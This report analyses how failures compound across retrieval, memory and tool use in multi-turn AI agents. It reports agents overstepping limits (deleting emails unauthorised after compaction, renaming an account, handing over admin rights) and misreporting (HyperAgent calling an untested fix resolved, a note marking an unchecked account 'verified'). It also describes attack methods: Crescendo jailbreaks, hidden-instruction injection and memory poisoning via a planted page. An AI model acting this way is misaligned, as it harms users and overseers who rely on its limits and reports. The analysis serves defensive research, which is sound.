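# How failures build up across retrieval, memory and tool use in multi-turn AI agents

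## How an agent uses retrieval, memory and tools

An AI agent is a large language model in a program that lets it call tools repeatedly and act on the results. The tools may search the web, read files, run code, send email or make payments. Many agents also keep notes from one conversation to the next. People use agents to write and debug software, do research and handle office work.

An agent can go wrong in a single reply, as a chatbot can, or over several. Suppose it looks up a page with a wrong bank account number, saves the number in its notes, and uses it to pay an invoice a week later. Someone who sees only one of these steps will find nothing odd. Failures that build up like this, called chained failures here, can start with an accident or an attacker, but both kinds pass through the same retrieval, memory and tool systems.

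### One turn, step by step

The language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces another. It cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program must send all the information the model needs with every call. The text the program sends is the model's context.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a turn of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Before sending the request to the model, the program puts other text in front of it: a system message, definitions of the available tools, standing instructions, a description of the folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder.

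The model first returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, in this case a command to print the README. The program runs the command, adds the tool call and the file's text to the context, and runs the model again. The model may return another tool call, and the cycle repeats until it produces a message without one, such as a report that it has added the diagram. The user objects that the diagram lacks the bike shed, which begins a new turn with everything from the old one still in the context.

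Authors use the terms step, turn, session and trajectory loosely, so this report defines them here. A step is one model decision together with the tool call, if any, that it triggers. For example, printing the README is a step. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does until it replies. A session is a run of turns that share one context, so the complaint about the bike shed starts a second turn in the same session, while starting afresh the next morning opens a new session. The trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and results from the first step to the last, over one or more sessions. Bolin mentions that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and a user who reads only the closing message sees very little of that.

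In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's procedure as two nested loops. The outer loop waits for a user message and adds it to the agent's state. The inner loop calls the model, adds its response, runs any tools it requested and adds their results, repeating until a response contains no tool call. They based this on Codex's source code and report that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Goose share the core design. Almost every line of the algorithm adds something to the state. Only the line that shortens the context when it grows too long can remove anything, and it doesn't check whether the text it keeps is correct.

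### Retrieval ranks by likeness

Retrieval means searching a document store or the web and placing the results in the model's context. Some programs search automatically on every user input and others offer search as a tool that the model can call, as Sypherd and Belle (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, explain. The commonest kind of store is a vector database. Software converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar lists. When a query comes in, the software converts that too and compares it with the stored passages. A usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

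sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the query and d is the embedding of a passage. The program puts the few passages with the highest scores into the context.

The formula uses only q and d, and neither records whether the passage is true, who wrote it, or whether it is out of date. If a company's store holds both last year's and this year's refund policies, both will match a question about refunds, and the old one will rank first if its wording is closer to the question. A stranger's page can also rank highly if its author guessed what people would ask. Web search engines weigh other signals besides similarity, and builders can add filters for date and source, but someone has to keep the dates and source labels correct.

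Sypherd and Belle count grounding and timeliness among the benefits of retrieval, since the model can draw on accurate, current text instead of what it learned in training. That is fair for a store that people maintain, because the maintenance keeps the text accurate. An agent that searches the open web has no such guarantee.

### When the context fills up

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the limit is 1,000,000 tokens. The useful limit is often lower, because a model's reasoning tends to get worse as the input grows, an effect engineers call context rot.

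Agents keep long histories within the context window by compaction. When the context passes a threshold, such as 95% of the window, the program typically has a model write a summary and continues from that. The full history may stay in storage, but the model no longer receives it. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, making a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history with Fable 5 would cost about $13 per user query and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore keep the existing summary, and the next compaction summarizes a text that already includes it.

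The program has to write the summary before it knows what the user will ask next. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summarizing removes 90–99% of the tokens, with no guarantee that two runs will keep the same information.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured one consequence of compaction. The researchers gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After the context had passed 100,000 tokens and the program had summarised it, the researchers sent a short message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent then deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had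 lost the instruction to wait. When the researchers repeated the instruction in their first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In the session the paper illustrates, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail.

In their larger test suite, compactors kept 17% of such constraints on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the conditions, and retention reached about 90% on one dataset when contexts were only 10,000 tokens long. Most of the compactors were small or open-weight models, so 17% is a poor estimate for a leading commercial agent, but losing a single sentence is enough to produce the inbox result.

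Constraints seem to survive compaction when the user's own messages survive. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a different explanation, which seems less likely: constraints vanish because the compactor rewrites the text, and shortening alone is harmless. It cites a method that replaces old tool results with placeholders and solves as many coding tasks as summarising does. But solving a task doesn't show that the agent respected limits on how to do it. Wang and colleagues also tested a compactor that keeps the five most recent turns unchanged, and it retained practically none of the constraints they had placed at the start of a session.

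Tirmazi and colleagues ran a more artificial test on Anthropic's compaction service. They put 15,000 items in the context, told the service that the summary would be used only to check whether a given item was on the list, and then asked about items. The answers were wrong about as often as random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for this kind of question, made far fewer errors. Few users need to recall 15,000 items, but the test shows that telling a summariser what matters may not be enough. The model that works from the summary also can't notice the loss because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nobody can detect a summary's errors from the compacted context alone.

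### Long-term memory: write, consolidate, read

The program makes a summary for use in the current session. Long-term memory is text that the agent saves and the program puts back into the context in later turns or sessions. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a bigger context window does not replace long-term memory, because nothing in the window carries over to the next session by itself.

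The first operation is writing to memory, and often a second model reviews the conversation and picks out what to save. An assistant that plans meals, for example, should save a user's nut allergy but not the fact that there is rice in the cupboard today. Sypherd and Belle warn that the wording of the reviewer's task matters, because a model that is asked whether a conversation contains anything useful will probably find something.

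The memory system then consolidates its entries by merging, compressing, linking or discarding them. Lin and colleagues note that a summariser authorised to edit the memory can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a related problem called authority collapse, in which consolidation keeps a claim but drops the limits its source set on its use. This occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Skipping consolidation doesn't solve the problem, because a store that only adds entries also keeps stale ones. The same paper reports that agents with such stores did worse than agents with no memory in tests where earlier facts later reversed.

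To read from memory, the program uses embedding similarity, keywords or graph links to select entries that fit the new request, then places them in the context. Here too, a similarity score doesn't account for whether an entry is true or for its date.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for text that attackers plant in memory, put the cycle into two equations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

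cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the content of the memory after session t, and M₀ is empty. τₜ (tau) is the part of the trajectory from session t: the user's prompt xₜ, each action with its result, and the final reply. U is whatever the memory system does to turn the old memory and the new record into the new memory, so it covers both writing and consolidating. The read function ρ (rho) takes the memory that the previous session left and the new prompt, and returns cₜ, the text that the program places in the context with that prompt.

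The equations simplify. Each session in MemoryDojo has a single user prompt and hence a single turn, and U runs only when the session ends, while some products, ChatGPT among them, save notes during a conversation. Still, writing out the third session is instructive:

c₃ = ρ(U(U(M₀, τ₁), τ₂), x₃)

The record τ₁ contains every tool result from the first session, including the text of any web page the agent opened. A sentence from such a page can therefore reach the third session even if the agent never reopens the page. The sentence passes through U twice on the way, and the definition of U does not require it to preserve the sentence's wording or a record of its source.

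### One context, and nothing that enforces authority

User requests, retrieved pages, remembered notes and tool results all reach the model as text in one context. Nothing in that text enforces which source has authority.

Developers do label the text. Codex, for example, assigns roles to messages, which Bolin lists in descending order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Content from tools and documents should rank below the user, and developers train models to respect this order. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the hierarchy as a training objective and behavioural expectation that the architecture does not guarantee. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly considers delimiters and written warnings useful but not a hard security boundary.

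A programmer can send a command and user input to an ordinary database through separate channels, and the database will then never execute the input, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that language models, which predict the next token from all the text so far, have no equivalent separation. He thinks it quite possible that no one will ever completely fix this weakness.

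Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role tags affect models' internal activations. They trained probes, small classifiers that take these activations as input, to recognise which role tag surrounds a piece of text. They then wrapped an entire conversation in user tags. Despite these tags, the probes gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being its reasoning, against 2% for user text. In 1,000 trials where planted text tried to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes showed the least confusion about roles and 70% when they showed the most.

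The labels still offer some protection. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, ordinary planted commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against every model except one, where they succeeded in 26%. Training usually makes models resist familiar attacks, but builders can't rely on it to stop every attack.

Information may also lose its label when it is stored and later retrieved. In MemoryDojo, the program joins the retrieved notes to the user's request, and Sypherd and Belle describe passing remembered information to the model through the user or system prompt. Even without an attacker, a sentence that first arrived as a tool result, the lowest-ranked source, can therefore return in the next session in a place meant for the user's or the developer's words.

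### Names for what goes wrong

A jailbreak is a prompt from an adversarial user that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. For instance, a user who wants instructions for making an illegal drug presents the request as research for a novel, and the model supplies the instructions.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application, and the model follows it, which deceives the recruiter.

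Neither term covers accidents, for which the vocabulary of dependable computing is more useful. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

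For example, a purchasing agent might read a supplier's web page that misprints a £51 price as £15. The misprint is the fault. The agent saves £15 in its memory, and this wrong entry is the error. The failure occurs when the agent later sends the customer a quotation based on £15. Until then the error is latent, meaning present but undetected. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never affect a system's external behaviour, because something overwrites them or that part of the state is never needed.

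What counts as a fault depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If a search component returns an outdated page, that is a failure of the component and an external fault for the model that receives the page. An attack is an external fault that somebody causes on purpose. An external fault can do damage only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one in. One such vulnerability in an agent is the lack of separation between instructions and data.

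## What counts as a chained failure

A wrong web page can do its damage at once, when an agent reads it and gives a wrong answer. In a chained failure the damage comes later, after the agent has stored the error and acted on it. A failure is chained if it passes three tests:

1. It takes more than one turn, and an earlier turn leaves something behind that a later turn uses.
2. At least two of retrieval, memory and tool use carry the error or act on it.
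3. Removing any one link would have prevented it.

Some agents run on a schedule or react to incoming mail. For these agents, a turn begins with the event that starts the work instead of a user's message.

Many agents search the web and save notes by calling tools, so a single web search could count as both retrieval and tool use. To avoid this double counting, in this report searching counts only as retrieval, saving and reading notes count only as memory, and every other tool call counts as tool use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed agent runs, similarly classifies each item by the role it plays in the particular failure.

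A link is an event whose result a later event used. To remove a link, one supposes that the agent or its tools had worked properly at that point, leaves everything earlier as it was, and works out whether the failure would still have followed. Models choose their words partly at random, so the answer is a probability:

Δᵢ = P(F) − P(F | link i corrected)

P(F) is the share of reruns that end in the failure when nobody intervenes. The last term is the share that still end in it when link i alone works properly. If that share is close to zero, the failure depended on that link. Few studies have such reruns. Wang, Wen and colleagues instead judged from the records which safeguards could have caught each failure, and they acknowledge that confirming those judgments would require rerunning the agents with the safeguards in place.

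Duplicate sources can hide a link. If two web pages list the same wrong number, correcting only one doesn't change the later turn, so neither page seems to matter. But the later turn used the search result, whichever page it came from, so the two pages together count as one link in the chain.

### An invented example: paying a supplier

In this invented case, a company has a purchasing agent with web search, long-term memory and a payment tool. One of its suppliers has a bank account ending in 9038. An old page on the supplier's website still lists an account ending in 4471, which now belongs to a division the supplier has sold. The supplier's invoices don't show an account number. Under company rules, the agent may pay invoices above 20,000 euros only into an account that has already received a payment. Otherwise, a clerk must phone the supplier.

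| Turn | What the agent saw | What it stored | What a reviewer of that turn would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An employee asks for the supplier's account number. | The request and the search results, with the outdated page ranked first | Nothing in long-term memory. Its reply, "account ending 4471", stays in the session's context. | The answer matches a page on the supplier's own website. |
| 2. The employee asks the agent to save the number. | The request, with turn 1 still in the context | "verified account 4471", without the page's date or address | The agent saved what the employee asked it to save. |
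| 3. A week later, in a new session, an employee asks it to pay an invoice for 18,400 euros. | The request, the invoice and the saved note | "payment to 4471 confirmed", after the payment tool returned "success" | An employee asked for the payment, the amount is right, and the account matches the saved record. |
| 4. The next day, an employee asks it to pay a further 22,100 euros. | The request, the invoice and both notes | A second confirmation | The account has already received a payment, as the rule requires. |

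The outdated page is the fault, and the note "verified account 4471" is the error. The reply in turn 1 is already a small failure because the employee wanted the current number, but no money is lost until somebody makes a payment. The tests therefore have to apply to one named failure at a time. Of these two failures, only the payment of 18,400 euros passes them.

The agent added the word "verified" when it wrote the note, although nobody had verified the account, and it dropped the date and source that would have allowed someone to check. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a similar error in a real run of HyperAgent, a group of cooperating agents that repair software. HyperAgent was working on a bug in a plotting library. One agent ran a test that opened an interactive window and needed a person to operate it, so the only output was a message about fonts. The agent still reported that the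 bug was resolved, and remarked at the end of its report that the output was just an example. The planning agent left out the remark, described the fix as tested and ended the task.

The payment tool's "success" means only that the bank accepted the transfer. The tool has no information on whether the supplier owns the account, but the agent also records this result in its notes as evidence that the account is right.

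Correcting any one of the links would probably have prevented the loss. If the search had ranked the current page first, the agent would have stored 9038. If the note had read "4471, from an undated page, not checked", the agent would have had a reason to look again, though it might have ignored the warning. If the payment tool had held first payments to a new account until a clerk approved them, the clerk could have phoned the supplier. The second payment has one more link, the stored confirmation, because without it the invoice would have gone to a clerk under the 20,000-euro rule.

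In this test, removing a link means correcting it, because deleting it can hide its effect. Without the note, the agent would search again in turn 3 and might find the same outdated page and make the same payment. The note would then look irrelevant, even though the payment relied on it in the actual sequence.

### The same chain with a planted page

Now suppose the page is fake. A stranger put it online, worded it so that the search ranks it first, and listed their own account, which also ends in 4471. The agent gives the employee the same number as before, the employee asks the agent to save it, and the agent writes the same note.

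Turn 2 is slightly different from the accidental version, because the fake page's text is still in the context and a careful model might notice something odd about it. The new session a week later has no such difference. In the notation used earlier for memory, the program builds the context for the second session as

c₂ = ρ(M₁, x₂)

In both versions, the memory M₁ contains "verified account 4471" and the new prompt x₂ is a request to pay the invoice, so the model receives the same input c₂ and will pay with the same probability. The payment tool then returns "success", the agent stores the same confirmation, and the payment of 22,100 euros follows in the same way.

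Security researchers call the second version memory poisoning. An attacker gets a false fact or an instruction into an agent's long-term memory, and it affects what the agent does later. The fake page contains only a false fact, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would not flag it.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks that unfold over many turns, provides a compact way to describe the difference. It represents an interaction as a series of quadruplets ⟨p, a, o, r⟩: the user's prompt, the agent's action, the resulting observation, and the agent's reply. An attacker who controls outside content replaces some of the observations. In the supplier case, the attacker replaces only one, the search result in turn 1. All the later prompts and observations are genuine, including the employees' requests to pay.

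The accident and the attack still differ outside the agent. An attacker can publish many fake pages and keep adjusting them until one ranks first, while an outdated page ranks first only by chance. The company may get its money back from a former division of its supplier, but it is unlikely to get it back from a thief. Some defences also work against only one of the two. A filter that discards old pages would stop the accident, but an attacker can put today's date on a fake. Keeping the page's address in the note would help in both cases, because a clerk could open the page and compare it with the supplier's current one.

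### Turns that look harmless

None of the reviewers in the table finds anything wrong. This is common in chained failures and is the main reason to study them separately, but it isn't part of the definition.

Whether a turn looks wrong depends on who reviews it. A clerk who knows the supplier's current account would object in turn 1. A reviewer with a rule against the word "verified" in unsourced notes would object in turn 2. If the definition required every turn to look harmless, the same sequence of events would count as a chained failure at one company but not at another.

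Many authors hold that chained failures are harder to catch than single-turn jailbreaks. If only failures that escape a review of each turn on its own counted as chained, that claim would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

Some existing test cases have this problem. When Jiang and colleagues prepare text for their memory-poisoning tests, a judge model rates whether it is covert enough to escape notice, and the attacking model revises it in response to the rating. This is sensible for a benchmark of determined attackers, but it selects for entries that look innocent. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often chained failures look innocent in general, let alone how often accidental ones do.

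### Jailbreaks, injections and plain bad luck

A single-turn jailbreak has one prompt and one harmful reply, and needs no retrieval, memory or tools. The person who writes the prompt also wants the result, whereas in the supplier case the users are the victims.

Multi-turn jailbreaks are closer to a chained failure. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced one called Crescendo. The attacker starts with a general, harmless question about a topic. Each later message refers to the model's last reply and asks for slightly more, until the model writes something it would have refused to write if asked directly. The researchers compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

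An automated version of the attack made ten attempts at each of 50 harmful tasks, with up to ten rounds of conversation per attempt. It succeeded at least once on 98% of the tasks against GPT-4 and on all of them against Gemini Pro. On average, 56.2% of individual attempts succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. These models are now old, and GPT-4 did most of the judging, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

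A smaller experiment in the same paper is more useful here because it measures the effect of removing a turn. The attack aimed to make LLaMA-2 70b, an open-weight model from Meta, write a paragraph containing a swear word. The full attack had three messages: one about the history of swearing, one about the history of that word, and a request for a paragraph using "it". Russinovich and colleagues measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I cannot". After all three messages, the probability of compliance was 99.9%. Without the opening message, it fell to 17.3%. When the last message named the word instead of relying on the model's reply to supply it, the probability was below 1%.

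This was one short conversation with one model, and the first word of an answer is a rough measure of compliance. Still, the removal test requires this kind of rerun. The result also shows why the test needs some tolerance, since the failure became much rarer but still happened 17.3% of the time.

Crescendo takes several turns, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones, but it isn't a chained failure because it works on a chatbot without retrieval, long-term memory or tools. Only the conversation carries the attack forward. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of methods for attacking models to test them, points out that models that keep little or no conversation history resist Crescendo better. Starting a new session should therefore break the attack, whereas the supplier note is still there a week later.

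Attackers can also use a long conversation to make an agent do something harmful with its tools. Jiang and colleagues call this intent hijacking and distinguish it from a conventional multi-turn jailbreak, which aims to produce harmful text. Intent hijacking involves only one of the three components, tool use, so it too falls outside the definition unless the agent also saves part of the attacker's story to memory and relies on it later.

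The CV with the hidden instruction is a one-shot injection, in which a single text contains the whole command. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with attacks that spread the command over several observations. In one of their examples, the user wants a calendar event and the attacker wants an email sent. The attacker adds a mailbox search between the two, which makes the email look like a natural part of the work.

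A chained failure differs from a one-shot injection in that its effect outlasts the turn in which the agent read the planted text. The number of planted texts doesn't separate the two, since the fake supplier page is a single text and starts a chain that lasts over a week.

An agent can also make several unrelated mistakes. Suppose it pays the supplier into the wrong account and, in the same week, orders the wrong paper for the printer. Neither mistake depended on anything the other left behind, and preventing one would not have prevented the other. The distinction is harder to draw when both mistakes contribute to one bad outcome. Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault in 34 of 95 failed runs, so a long run with several errors is not necessarily a chain.

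### Hard cases

#### The agent that became Alex Turner

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) tests agents on office work in a simulated software company. The company has internal websites, a chat service, and simulated colleagues whose messages come from a language model. In one task, the agent has to ask a colleague where to find a code repository, copy it, and start a server.

Wang, Wen and colleagues examined the released log of a run with Amazon's Nova Pro model. The agent had administrator rights in the chat service. It opened the user administration page and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. (Xu and colleagues had written that it renamed another user, but the log shows that it renamed itself.) It guessed two web addresses and ran two web searches, none of which helped. Then it sent its question to a different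 colleague, Mike Chen, with the greeting "Hi Alex". It answered each of the next 81 prompts to continue by reporting that it was waiting for Alex Turner, until the run ended after 22 minutes. It had copied nothing, and its account still had the wrong name.

This error involves only tool use, so it does not count as a chained failure, even though the mistaken record that Alex has received the question lasts through every new turn opened by an automatic prompt to continue. The agent used nothing from its searches, and the mistake stayed in the session's context without passing through long-term memory.

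It is also doubtful that the steps depend on each other as the removal test requires. Wang, Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the decision to rename the account. Yet if the agent had kept its own name and still written to Mike Chen, it would probably have waited just as long. If it had changed its name but written to the real Alex Turner, it might well have received an answer. The renaming and the waiting may be two separate failures of an agent that didn't check who was who, and the log of a single run isn't enough to tell.

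It would have been a chained failure if the agent had saved a note that it had asked Alex, and a new session the next morning had kept waiting because of that note. Memory would then have carried the error from one session to the next.

#### An injection that finishes within one turn

A user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page tells it to email a file to a stranger. The agent reads the page, sends the file, and then replies with the summary. The failure involves both retrieval and tool use, and correcting either would have prevented the harm. But everything happens before the agent replies, so this is a one-shot injection. A reviewer who examines the whole turn sees both the page and the email and can connect them, whereas in the supplier case a reviewer of turn 3 sees the payment but not the page.

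The end of a turn is a useful boundary because that is where a user normally gets to see a result and object to it. Very long turns can still cause some of the same problems as chains of turns. One turn may contain hundreds of tool calls, and the program may compact the context halfway through, so the page's text can disappear before the turn ends. A filter that judges one tool call at a time also receives the email without the page.

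#### Harm that any check would have stopped

Suppose the purchasing company required a clerk's approval for every payment above 10,000 euros but had forgotten to switch the check on. A working check would have stopped the payment of 18,400 euros on turn 3, whether or not the page was outdated. The payment is still a chained failure, because the wrong number passed from the search result to the note and from the note to the payment tool. Even if the check had blocked this payment, the wrong note would have remained in memory, and an invoice for 9,000 euros would have got through the next day because it was below the limit.

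Obvious harm can also happen without a chain. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes an experiment in which an attacker changed their Discord display name to impersonate someone else to an agent named Ash. In their existing channel, Ash detected that the user ID didn't match the new name and asked for verification. But Ash accepted the false name when the attacker opened a new private channel. The attacker then had Ash delete its files, including its memory and interaction logs, and hand over administrator rights.

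Checking the user ID against the owner's before any such deletion would have stopped the takeover. Memory was involved only because Ash destroyed it. According to The Decoder, no stored note or retrieved page carried the false identity, so tool use is again the only component that counts, and the takeover is not a chained failure.

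## How a small error grows over many steps

The wrong account number in the supplier example cost the company money because no later step corrected it. The outcome of a long run depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how often it repairs them, but the formula people usually quote covers only the mistakes.

### Multiplying success rates

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a run has n steps. The run then succeeds with probability

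P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 61% of 50-step runs and 37% of 100-step runs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find H, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step run without error. At p = 0.999, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes runs ten times as long feasible, so the formula can support optimism about AI agents as well as pessimism.

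The formula rests on four assumptions: mistakes at different steps are independent, the success rate p stays constant throughout a run, the agent never repairs a mistake, and any single mistake ruins the run. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for the calculation, and their own experiments show p falling as a run goes on.

### When one mistake ruins the run

Whether every step must be correct depends on the task. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) built three small games in which a program can work out the best moves at any point. In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list, working only from left to right, until the list matches a shorter one. Deleting the wrong item loses the game. In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching structure for a value, and a wrong branch adds steps. In GridWorld, the agent crosses a grid with holes and can usually walk back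 after a wrong move.

The tests mainly used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On the longest tasks, the success rate fell almost to zero in some cases while more than 60% of the individual moves were still among the best available. The gap between the two measures was especially large in ListWorld, probably because the agent can't undo anything there.

That gap is not very surprising, because an agent that gets 60% of its moves right will finish a ten-move task only 0.6% of the time if a single mistake fails the task. ListWorld therefore fits the simple formula reasonably well, but games in which the agent can backtrack fit it poorly.

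Rakhsha and colleagues also gave the agents correct information at every step. An accurate statement of the current state helped most in TreeWorld, while in ListWorld it helped most to replace the whole history with such a statement, which also removes any earlier miscount from the context. But across the three games, the two larger Qwen3 models did worse without the history. These were small models playing toy games with their reasoning mode switched off, so the exact figures don't apply to commercial agents.

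### Adding repair

Most office work allows some repair, and a model that includes it needs only one more number. Call the agent's state clean if its plan, notes and context contain no error that matters to the task, and contaminated if they do. At each step, a clean state becomes contaminated with probability e, and a contaminated state becomes clean again with probability r. If cₙ is the probability that the state is contaminated after n steps, then

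cₙ₊₁ = (1 − cₙ)e + cₙ(1 − r)

The first term covers runs that have just gone wrong, and the second covers runs that were already contaminated and stayed that way. For an agent that starts clean, the solution is

cₙ = e/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ)

With r = 0, this becomes 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, the failure rate from the first formula. The table shows the share of contaminated runs for e = 0.02, or one new error per 50 clean steps.

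| Repair rate r | After 20 steps | After 100 steps | Limit for very long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 63% | 67% |
| 0 | 33% | 87% | 100% |

Suppose an agent has an error rate of e = 0.02 and a repair rate of r = 0.01, and its developer can improve one of the two. Halving e to 0.01 reduces the contaminated share from 30% to 17% after 20 steps and from 63% to 43% after 100 steps. Raising r to 0.10 instead reduces it to 15% after 20 steps and 17% after 100 steps. Improving repair can therefore help about as much as improving accuracy in a short run, and far more in a long one.

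But cₙ describes only the state at step n. A repair doesn't undo what the agent did while the state was contaminated, so it has to come before any irreversible action. With r = 0.10, a contaminated state lasts ten steps on average, which is long enough for the agent to make a payment. The chance that the state is contaminated at some point in the first 20 steps is 33%, regardless of r.

### Past errors in the context

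The two-state model also assumes that e is constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it can rise. They gave language models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

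A model's accuracy may fall over a long conversation because the context gets longer (context rot) or because its own mistakes lead it to make more. One experiment separated these effects by changing the share of wrong answers in the conversation history and measuring accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

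Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes contains another mistake. They connect it to work from 2023 on how hallucinations snowball. Their appendix reports self-conditioning on more realistic tests, including one where agents shop on a simulated website.

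Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. This may be because their training rewards right answers over likely continuations. It may also be because the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons from scratch each time. Removing earlier history helped the other models too, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

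Reasoning also let models do more work in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of these numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six without reasoning. Those models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Self-conditioning in this simple form may no longer affect the leading agents.

The test counts a step as correct if the model adds the right number, even to a wrong total. It can therefore show whether old errors cause new ones, which concerns e, but not whether the model ever corrects the total, which is r. Self-conditioning also means that correcting an answer may not return an agent to a clean state. If the wrong answer stays in the context, the agent may remain more likely to err than one that was right from the start.

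### Early guesses that persist

In the adding task, the model has all the information it needs at every turn, but real users often reveal what they want bit by bit, and a model may guess at the rest. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to those guesses by splitting each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. One original instruction is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per message.

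The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. On average, scores were 39% lower when instructions were split across several messages than when the models received the original instruction in one message. Splitting the instructions also changed their wording, so the researchers ran a control in which the model received all the pieces at once as a list. Scores in the control were 95.1% of those for the originals, which means the new wording can explain only a small part of the drop.

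Running each conversation ten times made it possible to separate ability from reliability. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs (90th and 10th percentiles) grew by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their success in any one conversation depended much more on chance.

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to offer a full answer before they had the necessary facts, and then relied too heavily on that answer as new facts came in. In an extra test, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, scored 59.1 on four of the tasks when it received the facts one by one. Its score rose to 76.6 when the user repeated all the facts in a final message, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a fresh conversation. The final message held everything GPT-4o needed, so most of the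 remaining loss must come from what was already in the context. In terms of the two-state model, r was low even when the user supplied the correct information again.

Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others. The errors here differ in kind from those in the adding experiment, so the two results need not conflict. A model can avoid repeating an arithmetic error by working out each new sum carefully, but to drop a wrong assumption, it has to distinguish that assumption from what the user said. The reasoning models' answers were also 33% longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

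Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, all now old, and used another model to play the user. They think their results understate the problem, because the simulated user always supplied every necessary fact in the end. Their tasks included writing tool calls, but the models had no long-term memory and did not act on anything outside the conversation.

### Long runs of simple work

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each part of the work is simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. A small misreading could cause this. If an agent misreads a delivery date and believes its stock has arrived, it may try to fill the machine from an empty storeroom. It may then treat the failure as a new problem instead of checking the date.

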